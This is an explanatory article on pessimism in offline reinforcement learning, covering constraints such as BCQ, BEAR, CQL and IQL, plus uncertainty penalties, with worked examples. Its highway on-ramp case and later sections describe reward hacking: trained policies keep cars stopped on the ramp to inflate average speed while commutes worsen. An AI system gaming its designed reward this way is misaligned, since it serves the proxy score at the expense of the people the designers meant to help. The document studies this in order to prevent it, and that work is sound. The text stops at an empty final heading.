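# Offline Reinforcement Learning Pessimism as a Way to Limit Reward Extrapolation

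## What does it mean to trust a reward only in some states?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program that makes decisions) learns to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number given at each step by a rule that designers wrote or that a network learned from human judgements. Most agents learn by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent instead learns from a fixed record of what people or other programs did, and acts only after training ends. Such a record covers some situations well and others hardly at all, so researchers have built pessimism into offline methods. A pessimistic agent ranks its options by deliberately low estimates of their worth, and lowers those estimates further where the record has little data.

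Researchers introduced pessimism to guard against poor estimates. Designers also have reason to distrust the reward function itself, which may match what they want in the situations they had in mind but be badly wrong elsewhere. Whether pessimism can guard against both problems is an open question.

### States, policies and where a policy spends its time

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) uses a simulated highway with an on-ramp, where most cars follow a standard model of human driving and an agent controls the rest with a learned policy. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here the positions and speeds of the cars, though the agent observes only its own cars and their nearest neighbours. The *action* is the acceleration the agent gives to each car it controls. A *policy*, written $\pi$, assigns a probability to each action in each state.

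Rewards add up over time into the *return*, and later rewards count for less. A *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number just below 1, multiplies the reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. The *value function* $V^\pi(s)$ is the return one should expect when starting in state $s$ and following $\pi$. Its companion $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect when the first action is $a$, whatever $\pi$ would have chosen, and $\pi$ takes over afterwards. The two fit together step by step:

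$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V^\pi(s')\right]$$

where $s'$ is the state that comes next. An agent that knew the Q-values of the best policy would only have to pick the action with the highest one in each state. Many algorithms estimate those values and then do exactly that.

One more definition matters a good deal later. The *occupancy measure* $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted share of its time that a policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use it to rewrite the return, scaled by the constant $1-\gamma$, as a plain average of the reward $R$:

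$$J(\pi,R) = \sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

Suppose a reward function gives 10 points too many in some odd state. This inflates the return by a negligible 0.01 for a policy that spends a thousandth of its time there, but by 5 for a policy that spends half its time there. The same reward function can therefore give a fair score to one policy and an absurd score to another. Trusting a reward only in some states means marking off a *trusted region*, the states and actions in which the designer believes the reward tracks what they want, and discounting the scores of policies that leave it.

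### Learning with and without a second look

An online agent acts while it learns. If it overestimates an action's reward, it can take the action, receive a lower reward than it estimated, and reduce its estimate.

An offline agent has only a data set of transitions, each consisting of a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. The policy or mixture of policies that produced the data is the *behaviour policy*. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medicine, where hospitals have records of the treatments physicians chose, but nobody would let a half-trained policy try other treatments on patients.

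The *support* of the data is the set of states and actions to which the data distribution gives positive probability. *Coverage* is how well the data include the states and actions that a particular policy would visit. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) measures coverage by the largest ratio between the policy's occupancy of a state-action pair and that pair's share of the data. If a policy would spend 20 per cent of its time on a pair that makes up 1 per cent of the records, the ratio is at least 20. If the pair is missing from the data, the ratio is infinite. In the paper's basic error bound, which also needs assumptions about the functions that represent the values, a ratio of 20 has about the same effect as discarding nineteen of every twenty records.

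An offline agent is useful only if it acts differently from the recorded behavior. It therefore has to answer "what if" questions about choices nobody made, which Levine and colleagues regard as the core difficulty. They illustrate it with a policy that learns by imitation from data in which every recorded state is paired with the right action. Suppose the policy makes a mistake in one of every thousand states like those in the data. Over a task of 100 steps, we would hope for an average of 0.1 mistakes. But the best available bound grows with the square of the task's length, which gives ten mistakes, ignoring a constant factor. A single mistake can carry the policy into a state unlike any in the data, where it hasn't learned how to recover and may keep making mistakes until the task ends. If the policy can visit states itself during training and receive the right actions there, the bound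 drops to 0.1.

### Why the highest estimate is so often a mistake

The agent picks the action with the highest estimate, which may be the highest because the action is good or because the estimate is much too high. Errors in the estimates therefore matter more than they would if the agent ran into them at random.

The expected maximum of several noisy estimates is at least as large as the maximum of their expected values: $\mathbb{E}[\max_a X_a] \ge \max_a \mathbb{E}[X_a]$. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives a small example in which an agent starts in state A. It can go right and finish with a reward of 0, or go left, for no immediate reward, to state B, where it has many actions. Each of those gives a random reward with a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Going left is a mistake because its expected reward is 0.1 lower than that of going right.

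If B has ten actions and the agent tries each once, the best of the ten results will average about 1.44, so B looks excellent. More tries reduce this bias slowly. After 100 tries of each action, the best of the ten averages is still expected to be near 0.05, above the 0 on the right, and it takes roughly 240 tries of each before the expected maximum falls below zero. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) reports simulations of a textbook version of this problem, averaged over 100,000 runs. After 500 episodes, Q-learning, which updates on the highest estimate, still went left nearly twice as often as it should have.

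An offline learner can't shrink its overestimates by acting on them, as the online learner above does. Suppose a log contains one routine action 100 times, with a true mean reward of 0.5, and ten unusual actions once each, all with a true mean of 0. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, as before. The estimate for the routine action will typically be off by 0.1 and the estimates for the unusual actions by 1, and the highest of those ten will average about 1.5. An agent that takes the action with the highest estimate will choose an unusual one in about 97 of 100 such logs, and further training on the same log won't change its choice.

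Suppose the agent first subtracts from each estimate three times its standard error (the typical size of the error in an average). This lowers the estimate for the routine action by 0.3 and the estimate for each unusual action by 3. The agent now makes the wrong choice in fewer than one in a hundred logs. Jiang and Xie describe this kind of rule, which chooses by the lower end of a confidence interval, as pessimism in the face of uncertainty. They show that the agent's loss relative to the best action is at most the gap between the best action's true reward and that action's lower bound. This guarantee doesn't depend on how uncertain the other actions' estimates are. Online learners often choose by the upper end instead, because they learn about an uncertain action by trying it.

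In tasks with many steps, the errors also spread. An action's estimated Q-value includes the highest estimated Q-value in the next state, so an inflated estimate for an action missing from the data raises the estimates for the actions that lead up to it.

### Average speed and the on-ramp

So far, the recorded rewards were correct and only the estimates were wrong. In the highway example, the reward itself is the problem. The designer wants short commutes for everyone. This unstated objective is the *true reward*, which researchers use in experiments only to score the result. The agent trains on a *designed reward*, often called a proxy, which here is the cars' average speed. This is a reasonable choice because, as Laidlaw and colleagues point out, higher speeds are associated with better traffic when people drive normally.

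Pan and colleagues trained policy networks of different sizes with average speed as the reward. The smaller networks learned to merge onto the highway, which slows the other cars a little. The larger ones learned to keep their cars stopped on the ramp. Cars on the highway far outnumber cars on the ramp and no longer have to brake for merging cars, so the average speed rises. The average commute also gets longer, because the people on the ramp are stuck.

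Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and 2 are on the ramp. If the two merge, all 22 travel at 25 metres per second. If they stay on the ramp, the 20 travel at 30 and the 2 at zero, for an average of 27.3. The second outcome scores higher on the designed reward, and a sufficiently capable optimiser will find it. This is *reward hacking*, which means optimising the designed reward until the true reward falls below that of a familiar *reference policy*, here typical human driving. Laidlaw and colleagues put the threshold there because a designer whose optimised policy does worse might as well have kept the reference policy.

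A fuller statement of what the designer wants doesn't obviously close the gap. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) includes a plain-language brief for a traffic agent. In the brief, the collective speed of all cars comes first, and an automated car may wait a moment on the ramp if this prevents a jam, but cars shouldn't get stuck. A human reader sees at once that a short wait is acceptable and an endless one isn't, but someone who turns the brief into a formula has to decide how long a car may wait.

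Faulty rewards do not always end this way. Pan and colleagues tested nine in four simulators (traffic, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and a video game), and the true reward fell in five cases. In four of those, it fell abruptly, with a sudden change in behaviour as the networks grew. Their 2022 experiments used small networks, but Laidlaw and colleagues later found that the designed reward also failed in the traffic, pandemic and blood-sugar simulators when they optimised it without restraint.

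Laidlaw and colleagues found that average speed correlates positively with the true reward under a model of human driving. Pan and colleagues computed the correlation over the driving of their own learned policies and found it negative, which happened in none of their other environments. The set-ups may differ in detail, but this discrepancy is what one would expect if the two rewards agree over the states that human drivers visit and conflict over the states that the learned policies visit.

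### One problem or two?

An offline learner's value estimates are reliable only near the data, much as a designer's reward is reliable only in the situations the designer had in mind. In both cases optimisation pushes the policy towards the unreliable region, because the largest overestimates are there. In the traffic example the two unreliable regions are similar. Human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on an on-ramp, so the blocked ramp is missing from ordinary driving records, and the designer presumably didn't think of it either.

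Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, treat reward hacking and the exploitation of Q-value errors in offline learning as a single problem. They mainly study learned simulators, whose small inaccuracies agents also exploit, and they model the problem as a game. One player chooses a stand-in for the truth, and the other looks for the policy whose score under the stand-in differs most from its true score. If the stand-in is a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score outputs, the second player succeeds by reward hacking. If it is a Q-function learned from a fixed data set, the second player succeeds by steering to where there are no data and the Q-values are too high. Offline learning is therefore also a "proxy-hacking game". Their experiments cover only simulators, however, so the extension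 to rewards rests on substituting a reward model for the simulator.

Laidlaw and colleagues' method also keeps the agent close to a reference policy, but they call the resemblance to offline learning superficial. They argue that offline learning suffers from a lack of coverage, while in reward hacking the reward is wrong. They say offline algorithms might still help, but leave that for later work.

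The objection has force, because a poor value estimate comes from missing information and more data will repair it. If a thousand hours of blocked ramps were added to the log, with each moment labelled with the average speed, the agent's estimates for blocked ramps would become excellent. A pessimistic agent would then have no reason to avoid them, although the designed reward would be as wrong there as before. One can at least try to measure the support of a data set, but the trusted region depends on what the designer meant. The two match only to the extent that the data came from the sort of behaviour the designer had in mind.

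Even where they do coincide, confining an agent to the trusted region can limit how much it improves. Blocking the ramp lies outside ordinary driving, but so does much of what automated cars might do better than people. Levine and colleagues note that if the data contain no examples of the high-reward regions, the agent may have no way of discovering them. An agent confined to the trusted region is in a similar position by design. Its designers therefore have to ask how much improvement it forgoes by staying where its reward can be trusted. At the extreme, a policy that drove exactly as people do would never block a ramp, but it would not improve traffic either.

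## How do support constraints and conservative Q-learning work?

Support constraints and conservative Q-learning both aim to keep an agent close to its data. A support constraint restricts the policy by forbidding, or strongly discouraging, actions absent from the data. Conservative Q-learning instead changes the value function, lowering its estimates for actions that the agent favours but the data seldom contain. Researchers developed both to fix one step in Q-learning, the standard algorithm.

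### The step that leaves the data

Q-learning begins with arbitrary Q-values and improves them by repeating an operation called the *Bellman backup*. For each recorded transition, with state $s$, action $a$, reward $r$ and next state $s'$, the algorithm computes a target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

and moves $Q(s,a)$ towards it. The log supplies $s$, $a$, $r$ and $s'$, but it doesn't supply $a'$. The maximum runs over every possible action in the next state, including actions that nobody took there. For those, the output of the Q-network (the neural network that stores the Q-values) depends only on how it happens to generalise from other inputs.

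An overestimate that enters through this maximum shrinks only slowly as it spreads to earlier actions. With $\gamma = 0.99$, if the estimated value of an unseen action is 10 points too high, the estimate for the action leading to it becomes 9.9 points too high, and the estimate for an action a hundred steps earlier on the same path is still about 3.7 points too high.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this problem *extrapolation error* in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. To show its effect, they trained one agent to control a simulated hopping robot by trial and error. They trained a second agent with the same algorithm on the same transitions, but it did not choose any of the actions. The second agent did far worse in every trial. When they gave the algorithm a log from an expert, it soon learned to take non-expert actions, and its value estimates grew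 without limit.

More data doesn't fix this problem. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) trained a standard algorithm on expert data for a simulated running robot. The agent's Q-values were enormous even though its actual returns were negative, and extra samples didn't close the gap. Yet standard algorithms often did well on data from a policy that acted at random. Random data are poor demonstrations, but they contain every action, so the maximum is taken only over actions that appear in the data.

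### Restricting the choice of action

The direct repair is to take the maximum only over actions that the log contains in that state:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'\,:\,(s',a')\in \mathcal{D}} Q(s',a')$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the data set. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, if the environment is deterministic and the log consists of whole trajectories, this rule leads to a policy at least as good as the behaviour policy from any state in the log. The proof assumes a table with a separate entry for every state and action. A robot's motor commands are continuous, so hardly any two recorded commands are identical, and "contained in the log" needs a looser meaning.

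The practical algorithm, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), uses a *generative model*, a network that learns to produce actions like those recorded in a given state. In each state BCQ draws $n$ candidate actions from this model, lets another network adjust each by at most $\Phi$, and picks the candidate with the highest Q-value. BCQ imitates the data if it draws one candidate and makes no adjustment, and it becomes ordinary Q-learning with very many candidates and a wide adjustment. BCQ also trains two Q-networks and bases its target mostly on the lower of their two values. This reduces the value of states where the networks disagree, which tend to be unfamiliar.

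BCQ matched or beat the behaviour policy on every task in its original tests. In one test, the data came from a corrupted expert that took random actions 30 per cent of the time and noisy actions otherwise, and BCQ did much better than this demonstrator. But its advantage was less general than these results suggested. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested the methods of the time on data from a single behaviour policy, and none outperformed that policy. Kumar and colleagues also found that BCQ's performance often tracked that of plain imitation.

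### Matching support or matching density

Kumar and colleagues traced the weakness to BCQ's generative model, which reproduces how often the behaviour policy takes each action and so samples mostly common actions. This keeps the learned policy near the behaviour policy's *density*, meaning its action probabilities. A *support* constraint, which Kumar and colleagues define with a threshold $\varepsilon$, only prevents the learned policy from taking actions whose behaviour probability is below $\varepsilon$. The learned policy may divide its own probability among the remaining actions in any way.

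Suppose a state offers ten actions and the behaviour policy takes each 10 per cent of the time. One action is worth 10 and the others nothing, so the behaviour policy earns 1 on average, as does a policy that imitates it. A density constraint might limit the *KL divergence*, a common measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to 0.5. The learned policy can then take the good action about half the time and earn about 5. Under a support constraint with a threshold of 5 per cent, all ten actions qualify, so the policy can take the good one every time and earn 10. The log has many examples of the good action, so its estimate is already reliable, and the density constraint gives up half the available reward without improving accuracy.

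A tighter threshold still has a price. Kumar and colleagues bound the loss relative to the best possible policy by two terms, which in simplified notation are

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,C\,\delta \;+\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,b$$

Here $\delta$ is the typical error of a backup for the actions the constraint allows. $C$ measures how much the states visited by allowed policies can differ from those in the data, and equals 1 if only the behaviour policy is allowed. The value lost in a single backup because the constraint excludes the best action is $b$. Raising $\varepsilon$ shrinks $C$ and increases $b$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the multipliers are 9,900 for backup error and 100 for the restriction, so in the worst case a small backup error reduces value much more than a small restriction does. This is the argument for constraining the policy to some degree.

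Their algorithm, bootstrapping error accumulation reduction (BEAR), can only approximate the threshold because the behaviour policy's probabilities are unknown. It samples a few actions from the learned policy and a few from the data, then limits the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that compares the two sets by the similarity of their members. With only four or five samples from each, the statistic depends mainly on whether the two sets cover the same range, and much less on how often each action occurs. When Kumar and colleagues replaced it with a KL constraint, results on medium-quality data were worse, even after careful tuning. BEAR outperformed BCQ on that data and on random data, but its performance sometimes declined during long training runs.

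### Implicit Q-learning

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, removed the troublesome query altogether. Their method, IQL, learns a state value $V(s)$ from recorded actions alone by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[w\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\right],\qquad w=\begin{cases}\tau & \text{if } Q(s,a) > V(s)\\ 1-\tau & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

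If $\tau$ is 0.5, $V(s)$ is the ordinary average of the recorded actions' values. A larger $\tau$ penalises $V$ more for being too low than for being too high, which pulls it towards the value of the best recorded action. For two equally common actions worth 0 and 1, $V$ is 0.5 at $\tau = 0.5$ and 0.9 at $\tau = 0.9$. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the maximum over the actions in the support. Unseen actions never enter the calculation, however inflated their Q-values are. The backup then uses $r + \gamma V(s')$ as its target. This separate step averages over next states, so that a lucky transition does not make an action look good in IQL.

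IQL learns a policy by imitating the data, weighting each recorded action by $e^{\lambda(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$, where a larger $\lambda$ favours high-value actions more strongly. *HOFLON* (2025), a paper on controlling industrial processes, describes this step as a KL penalty that pulls the policy towards the recorded actions, most strongly towards the valuable ones. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) instead maximises the Q-function directly and adds an imitation term. That version evaluates the policy's own actions, so it partly abandons IQL's restriction to recorded actions.

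### The conservative loss, term by term

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, left the policy unconstrained and changed how the Q-function learns. Write $\pi$ for the learned policy and $\beta$ for the behaviour policy. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim \mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \mathcal{D},\,a\sim\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

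The squared term is the usual backup error, with a target $y$ that averages the next Q-values over the learned policy's actions. The first term lowers the values of actions that the learned policy takes, and the second raises the values of actions in the data. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of both effects, which cancel for an action that is equally frequent under the learned policy and in the data.

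The effect is easiest to see with a table, where each Q-value can change without disturbing the others. In a given state, the parts of the loss that involve one particular action are

$$\alpha\,\big(\pi(a|s)-\beta(a|s)\big)\,Q(s,a) + \tfrac12\,\beta(a|s)\,\big(Q(s,a)-y(s,a)\big)^2$$

The factor $\beta$ stands in front of the square because the action appears in the data with that frequency. Setting the derivative with respect to $Q(s,a)$ to zero and dividing by $\beta$ gives

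$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \alpha\left[\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)}-1\right]$$

If the learned policy takes an action half the time and the behaviour policy took it one time in twenty, its value drops by $9\alpha$. If the learned policy takes an action less often than the behaviour policy did, the value rises, by at most $\alpha$. For an action that never appears in the data, there is no squared error to limit the drop, so the value falls without limit. Kumar and colleagues exclude this case from their proofs by assuming that every action has a positive probability in the data.

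The learned policy's value in a state is the average of its Q-values, so the penalty on that value is $\alpha$ times the average of the bracket:

$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\left[\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)}-1\right] = \sum_a\frac{\pi(a|s)^2}{\beta(a|s)}-1 = \sum_a \frac{\big(\pi(a|s)-\beta(a|s)\big)^2}{\beta(a|s)}$$

The second equality follows from expanding the square, because each policy's probabilities add up to 1. The result is the *chi-squared divergence* between the two policies, as *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2021) points out. It is zero when the policies agree and positive otherwise. It penalises actions that are rare under the behaviour policy much more heavily than the KL divergence does. If a policy always takes an action that the behaviour policy takes 1 per cent of the time, the KL divergence is 4.6 and the chi-squared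 divergence is 99. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same divergence, measured over occupancies, to bound the harm from a flawed reward.

### A choice between two actions

In a simple example, the agent acts once, in a single state. The behaviour policy chose the common action 90 per cent of the time and the rare action 10 per cent of the time. The estimated values are 1.0 for the common action and 1.5 for the rare one, and $\alpha$ is 0.1.

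| Policy | Average estimate | Penalty | Conservative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the common action | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Always the rare action | 1.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Copy the behaviour policy | 1.05 | 0.00 | 1.05 |
| Rare action 32.5 per cent of the time | 1.16 | 0.06 | 1.11 |

Ordinary Q-learning would always take the rare action. With CQL's penalty, an agent that has to commit to one action chooses the well-covered one, which scores 0.99 against 0.60 for the rare one. An agent that can mix actions does better still, and its best mixture takes the rare action about three times as often as the behaviour policy did. CQL therefore limits how far the agent moves towards the rare action on the strength of its estimated value, without ruling it out. The limit depends heavily on $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$ the best mixture takes the rare action 12 per cent of the time, and at $\alpha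 = 0.025$ or below it does so every time. BEAR's ideal rule, with a threshold of 5 per cent, would allow the rare action every time, whatever the other settings.

The penalty depends on the rare action's share of the log, not on how many times it occurs. If the log held a million records, 100,000 of them would show the rare action and its estimate would be excellent, but the penalty for always taking it would still be 0.9. Subtracting a multiple of the standard error would instead give a penalty that shrinks as records accumulate. When the reward is correct, a lasting penalty is wasteful, and in Kumar and colleagues' theory, $\alpha$ can shrink as the data grow. When the designer distrusts the reward itself, a lasting penalty may be an advantage, since extra records improve only the estimates. That is a reason to keep $\alpha$ fixed, although the theory behind CQL doesn't specify at what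 level.

### What the lower bound guarantees

Kumar and colleagues prove that the value CQL assigns to a policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value, provided $\alpha$ is large enough. For every state $s$ in the data,

$$\hat V^{\pi}(s)\;\le\; V^{\pi}(s)\;-\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\chi^2(s_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big]\;+\;e(s)$$

where $\chi^2(s_t)$ is the divergence between the two policies in the state reached after $t$ steps, and $e(s)$ is an allowance for sampling error that shrinks as the log grows. The penalties add up along the path. A policy whose divergence is 1 in every state loses $0.1/(1-0.99) = 10$ points of value at $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$.

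The theorem assumes a table of Q-values, data in which every action has nonzero probability, and a loss whose first term uses the policy being evaluated. It also requires $\alpha$ to be large enough for the penalty to outweigh the sampling error term $e(s)$. If the backups contain no sampling error, any positive $\alpha$ is enough. The required $\alpha$ grows as the learned policy approaches the behaviour policy, because the divergence that multiplies $\alpha$ goes to zero. If the two policies are identical, the penalty is zero and cannot offset the sampling error.

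The bound applies to the policy's average value, not to each Q-value. In the example, when the policy always takes the rare action, the common action's Q-value rises to 1.1, above its estimate of 1.0. The agent would then prefer the common action. If it switched completely, the rare action's value would rise to 1.6 and the agent would switch back. The guarantee for the full algorithm requires the policy to change slowly during training, so Kumar and colleagues gave the policy a lower learning rate than the Q-function. They extended the bound to linear functions and some neural networks but left a rigorous treatment of deep networks for later.

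The CQL experiments suggest that the bound often holds in practice. On three data sets for the hopping robot, CQL's predicted values were 7 to 43 points below the policy's actual returns. BEAR's predictions were too high on all three, by 1,399 points in one case. Taking the lower of two Q-networks' estimates, a standard precaution, gave values that were 26 trillion too high on one data set. BEAR's weakness is that it constrains the policy but not the Q-function. On expert data, its Q-function gave higher values to random actions than to the recorded ones, and the gap widened during training until the policy's performance collapsed. CQL's Q-function kept giving higher values to the recorded actions.

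CQL is also simple to implement. In the practical version, the distribution in the first term favours actions that currently have high Q-values, so the term becomes the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of the Q-values. This adds about 20 lines of code to a standard algorithm and requires no model of the behaviour policy.

### The benchmark record

Kumar and colleagues tested CQL in 2020 on D4RL, a collection of logged data sets mostly for simulated robots, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. CQL roughly matched the best earlier methods on data from a single policy and beat them by a wide margin on data from a mix of policies. On a log that combined random and expert behaviour from a walking robot, CQL scored 91 and no other method scored above 3. In the two largest mazes, where a four-legged robot must reach a goal, CQL scored about 15 and every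 other method scored zero.

Some of these gaps came from the data sets. On a mixture of medium and expert walking data, imitation scored 11 and CQL 99 in the 2020 comparison. A year later, Kostrikov and colleagues reported 107.5 for imitation and 108.8 for CQL on a revised version of the same data. Over nine such locomotion tasks, CQL totalled 699, IQL 692, and imitation of only the best tenth of the trajectories 666. The methods differed more on six maze tasks, where the same selective imitation totalled 134, CQL 304 and IQL 378. The maze logs contain few or no complete routes to the goal, so the agent has to join pieces of different trajectories. An agent restricted to recorded actions can do this because each piece is in the data, but imitation can't.

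Later work found these methods sensitive to their settings and data. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) identified five changes to IQL's implementation that each cut its total score by 14 to 17 per cent, including skipping reward normalisation and setting $\tau$ too high. Zhang and colleagues mixed random and expert data and found that CQL's score fell as the random share rose from 50 to 90 per cent, an early sign of the over-conservatism that later methods try to reduce. The basic idea has lasted, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, includes IQL's loss with sample code and concludes that an offline agent can improve without maximising over unsupported actions.

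### Familiar actions in an unfamiliar pattern

All of these methods compare actions within a state. The backup evaluates the Q-function only in recorded states, because $s'$ comes from the log. However, Kumar and colleagues note in the CQL paper that the policy may still reach unfamiliar states once it acts. In the BEAR paper, Kumar and colleagues left direct constraints on the state distribution to future work.

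This matters for a reward that is trustworthy only in some situations. In the on-ramp example, suppose that the state consists of the cars' positions and speeds, and that human drivers stopped on the ramp stay put in any given second with probability 0.9, so they wait ten seconds for a gap on average. A policy that always stays put blocks the ramp permanently but never takes an unusual action, so it passes BEAR's test at any sensible threshold. CQL's penalty is only $\alpha(1/0.9-1)$, or about $0.11\alpha$ a second. Blocking the ramp raised the average speed from 25 to 27.3 metres per second in the earlier example, so $\alpha$ would have to exceed about 20 before the penalty cancelled the gain.

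The learned policy's departure from the data shows up in its occupancy measure. A car might stand on the ramp for a thousandth of the recorded time but nearly all of the time under the learned policy. The occupancy ratio is then almost a thousand, although the ratio of the probabilities of choosing "stay" in that state is barely above 1.

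## How do uncertainty penalties work, and what do they guarantee?

An *uncertainty penalty* is an amount subtracted from an estimated reward or value, and it grows with the uncertainty of the estimate. Unlike the penalty in conservative Q-learning, it shrinks as records accumulate. It can also apply to states, so it can penalize a policy for reaching an unfamiliar situation even if each action along the way was ordinary.

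### Two arms and a count

The simplest case is a *bandit*, a task with a single step in which the agent picks one of several actions, called arms, and receives a noisy reward. Suppose that arm A has an average reward of 0.6 over 100 trials and arm B has a reward of 0.9 from one trial. An agent that goes by the averages will pick B. Now subtract $1/\sqrt{n}$ from each average, where $n$ is the number of trials:

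$$\text{A: } 0.6 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0.9 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{1}} = -0.1$$

The agent now picks A, but more data could change that. If B's average stayed at 0.9, seven trials would raise its score to 0.52, and the agent would pick B.

If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the penalty $1/\sqrt{n}$ is exactly one standard error. That is too small for a guarantee, because an average misses the true mean by more than one standard error about a third of the time. With ten arms, at least one average is almost certain to miss by more than its penalty. Tripling the penalties brings the chance of any such miss below 3 per cent.

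### Why one well-covered option is enough

Suppose the penalties are large enough that no average is off by more than its own penalty. Write $\mu(a)$ for the true mean of arm $a$, $\Gamma(a)$ for its penalty and $L(a)$ for its penalised score. Then $L(a)$ is never above $\mu(a)$, because the penalty removes at least as much as any overestimate added. It is also never below $\mu(a) - 2\Gamma(a)$, because the average can be too low by at most $\Gamma(a)$ and the penalty takes off the same amount again. The agent picks the arm $\hat a$ with the highest score, so for any other arm $b$

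$$\mu(\hat a) \;\ge\; L(\hat a) \;\ge\; L(b) \;\ge\; \mu(b) - 2\,\Gamma(b)$$

The agent therefore loses at most $2\Gamma(b)$ by not choosing $b$, whatever the other arms' penalties are. With the penalties tripled, arm A's is 0.3, so the agent's choice is at most 0.6 worse than A, even if the log contains a thousand arms tried once each. The same bound for arm B is 6, which is too loose to be useful, because one trial is too little data to show whether B is better.

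### Penalties over many steps

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, carried this argument over to tasks with many steps. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step and works backwards. For each state and action it estimates the reward plus the value of the next state, subtracts a penalty, and cuts off any result that is negative or higher than the remaining steps could pay. It then picks the best action in each state, and the value of that action feeds into the estimates for the step before. If the states and actions fit in a table, the penalty is

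$$\Gamma_h(s,a) = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N_h(s,a)+1}}$$

where $N_h(s,a)$ is the number of times the log contains action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. The constant $\beta$ grows with the length of the task and with the size of the table. When there are too many states to count, Jin and colleagues describe each state and action by a list of features, and the penalty depends on how well the log covers similar features. They show that it is roughly proportional to the square root of the information that one more record of the same kind would add.

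The agent's loss relative to the best policy has two main sources. One is the error in the estimates along the agent's own path. The agent chose that path because its estimates were high, so these errors tend to be overestimates, an effect that Jin and colleagues call spurious correlation. The other is the error along the best policy's path, which nobody selected for its errors. If the penalties are large enough, they eliminate the loss from spurious correlation, and what is left is

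$$V^{*}(s) - V^{\hat\pi}(s) \;\le\; 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy, $\pi^*$ is the best policy, and $H$ is the number of steps. The sum is the total penalty that the best policy would incur in the real environment. Jin and colleagues call this an oracle property, because the algorithm does about as well as if it had known in advance which records would matter.

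Earlier theory usually assumed *all-policy coverage*, meaning that the log covers whatever any policy might do. For the highway, the log would need many examples of every possible traffic pattern, even absurd ones. Pessimism needs only *single-policy coverage*, meaning that the log covers one good policy. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) measures this with a coefficient $C^*$, which is Jiang and Xie's coverage ratio computed for the best policy alone. It equals 1 if the best policy produced the whole log. If the log mixes nineteen poor drivers with one excellent driver, $C^*$ is at most 20, and the poor drivers' only harm is to dilute the good records. Rashidinejad and colleagues note that their results extend to any comparison policy, not just the best one.

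The bounds can still be very loose. Suppose a task has 50 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 50, ignoring the factors for table size and confidence level. If the log contains each step of the best path 10,000 times, the bound on the loss is $2 \times 50 \times 50/100 = 50$. No policy can earn more than 50, so the bound guarantees nothing. With a million records of each step, the bound falls to 5.

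Later work tightened the penalty. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reviews versions that scale it with the variance of an action's outcomes as well as the number of records of that action. If an action always leads to the same reward and next state, the main term of the bound vanishes for that action, and a few records are enough.

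Pessimism isn't always the best way to use a log. Rashidinejad and colleagues examined bandits in which the behaviour policy already chose the best arm more than half the time. Picking the most frequent arm, whatever its rewards, then works very well. If the policy chooses the best arm with probability two-thirds and the log has 100 records, the chance that another arm is the most frequent is below 0.3 per cent, and this chance falls exponentially as the log grows. The worst-case loss of the pessimistic rule falls more slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of records. Pessimism does better in tasks with many steps, where its loss falls in inverse proportion to the number of records if the log is almost purely expert.

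### What no algorithm can avoid

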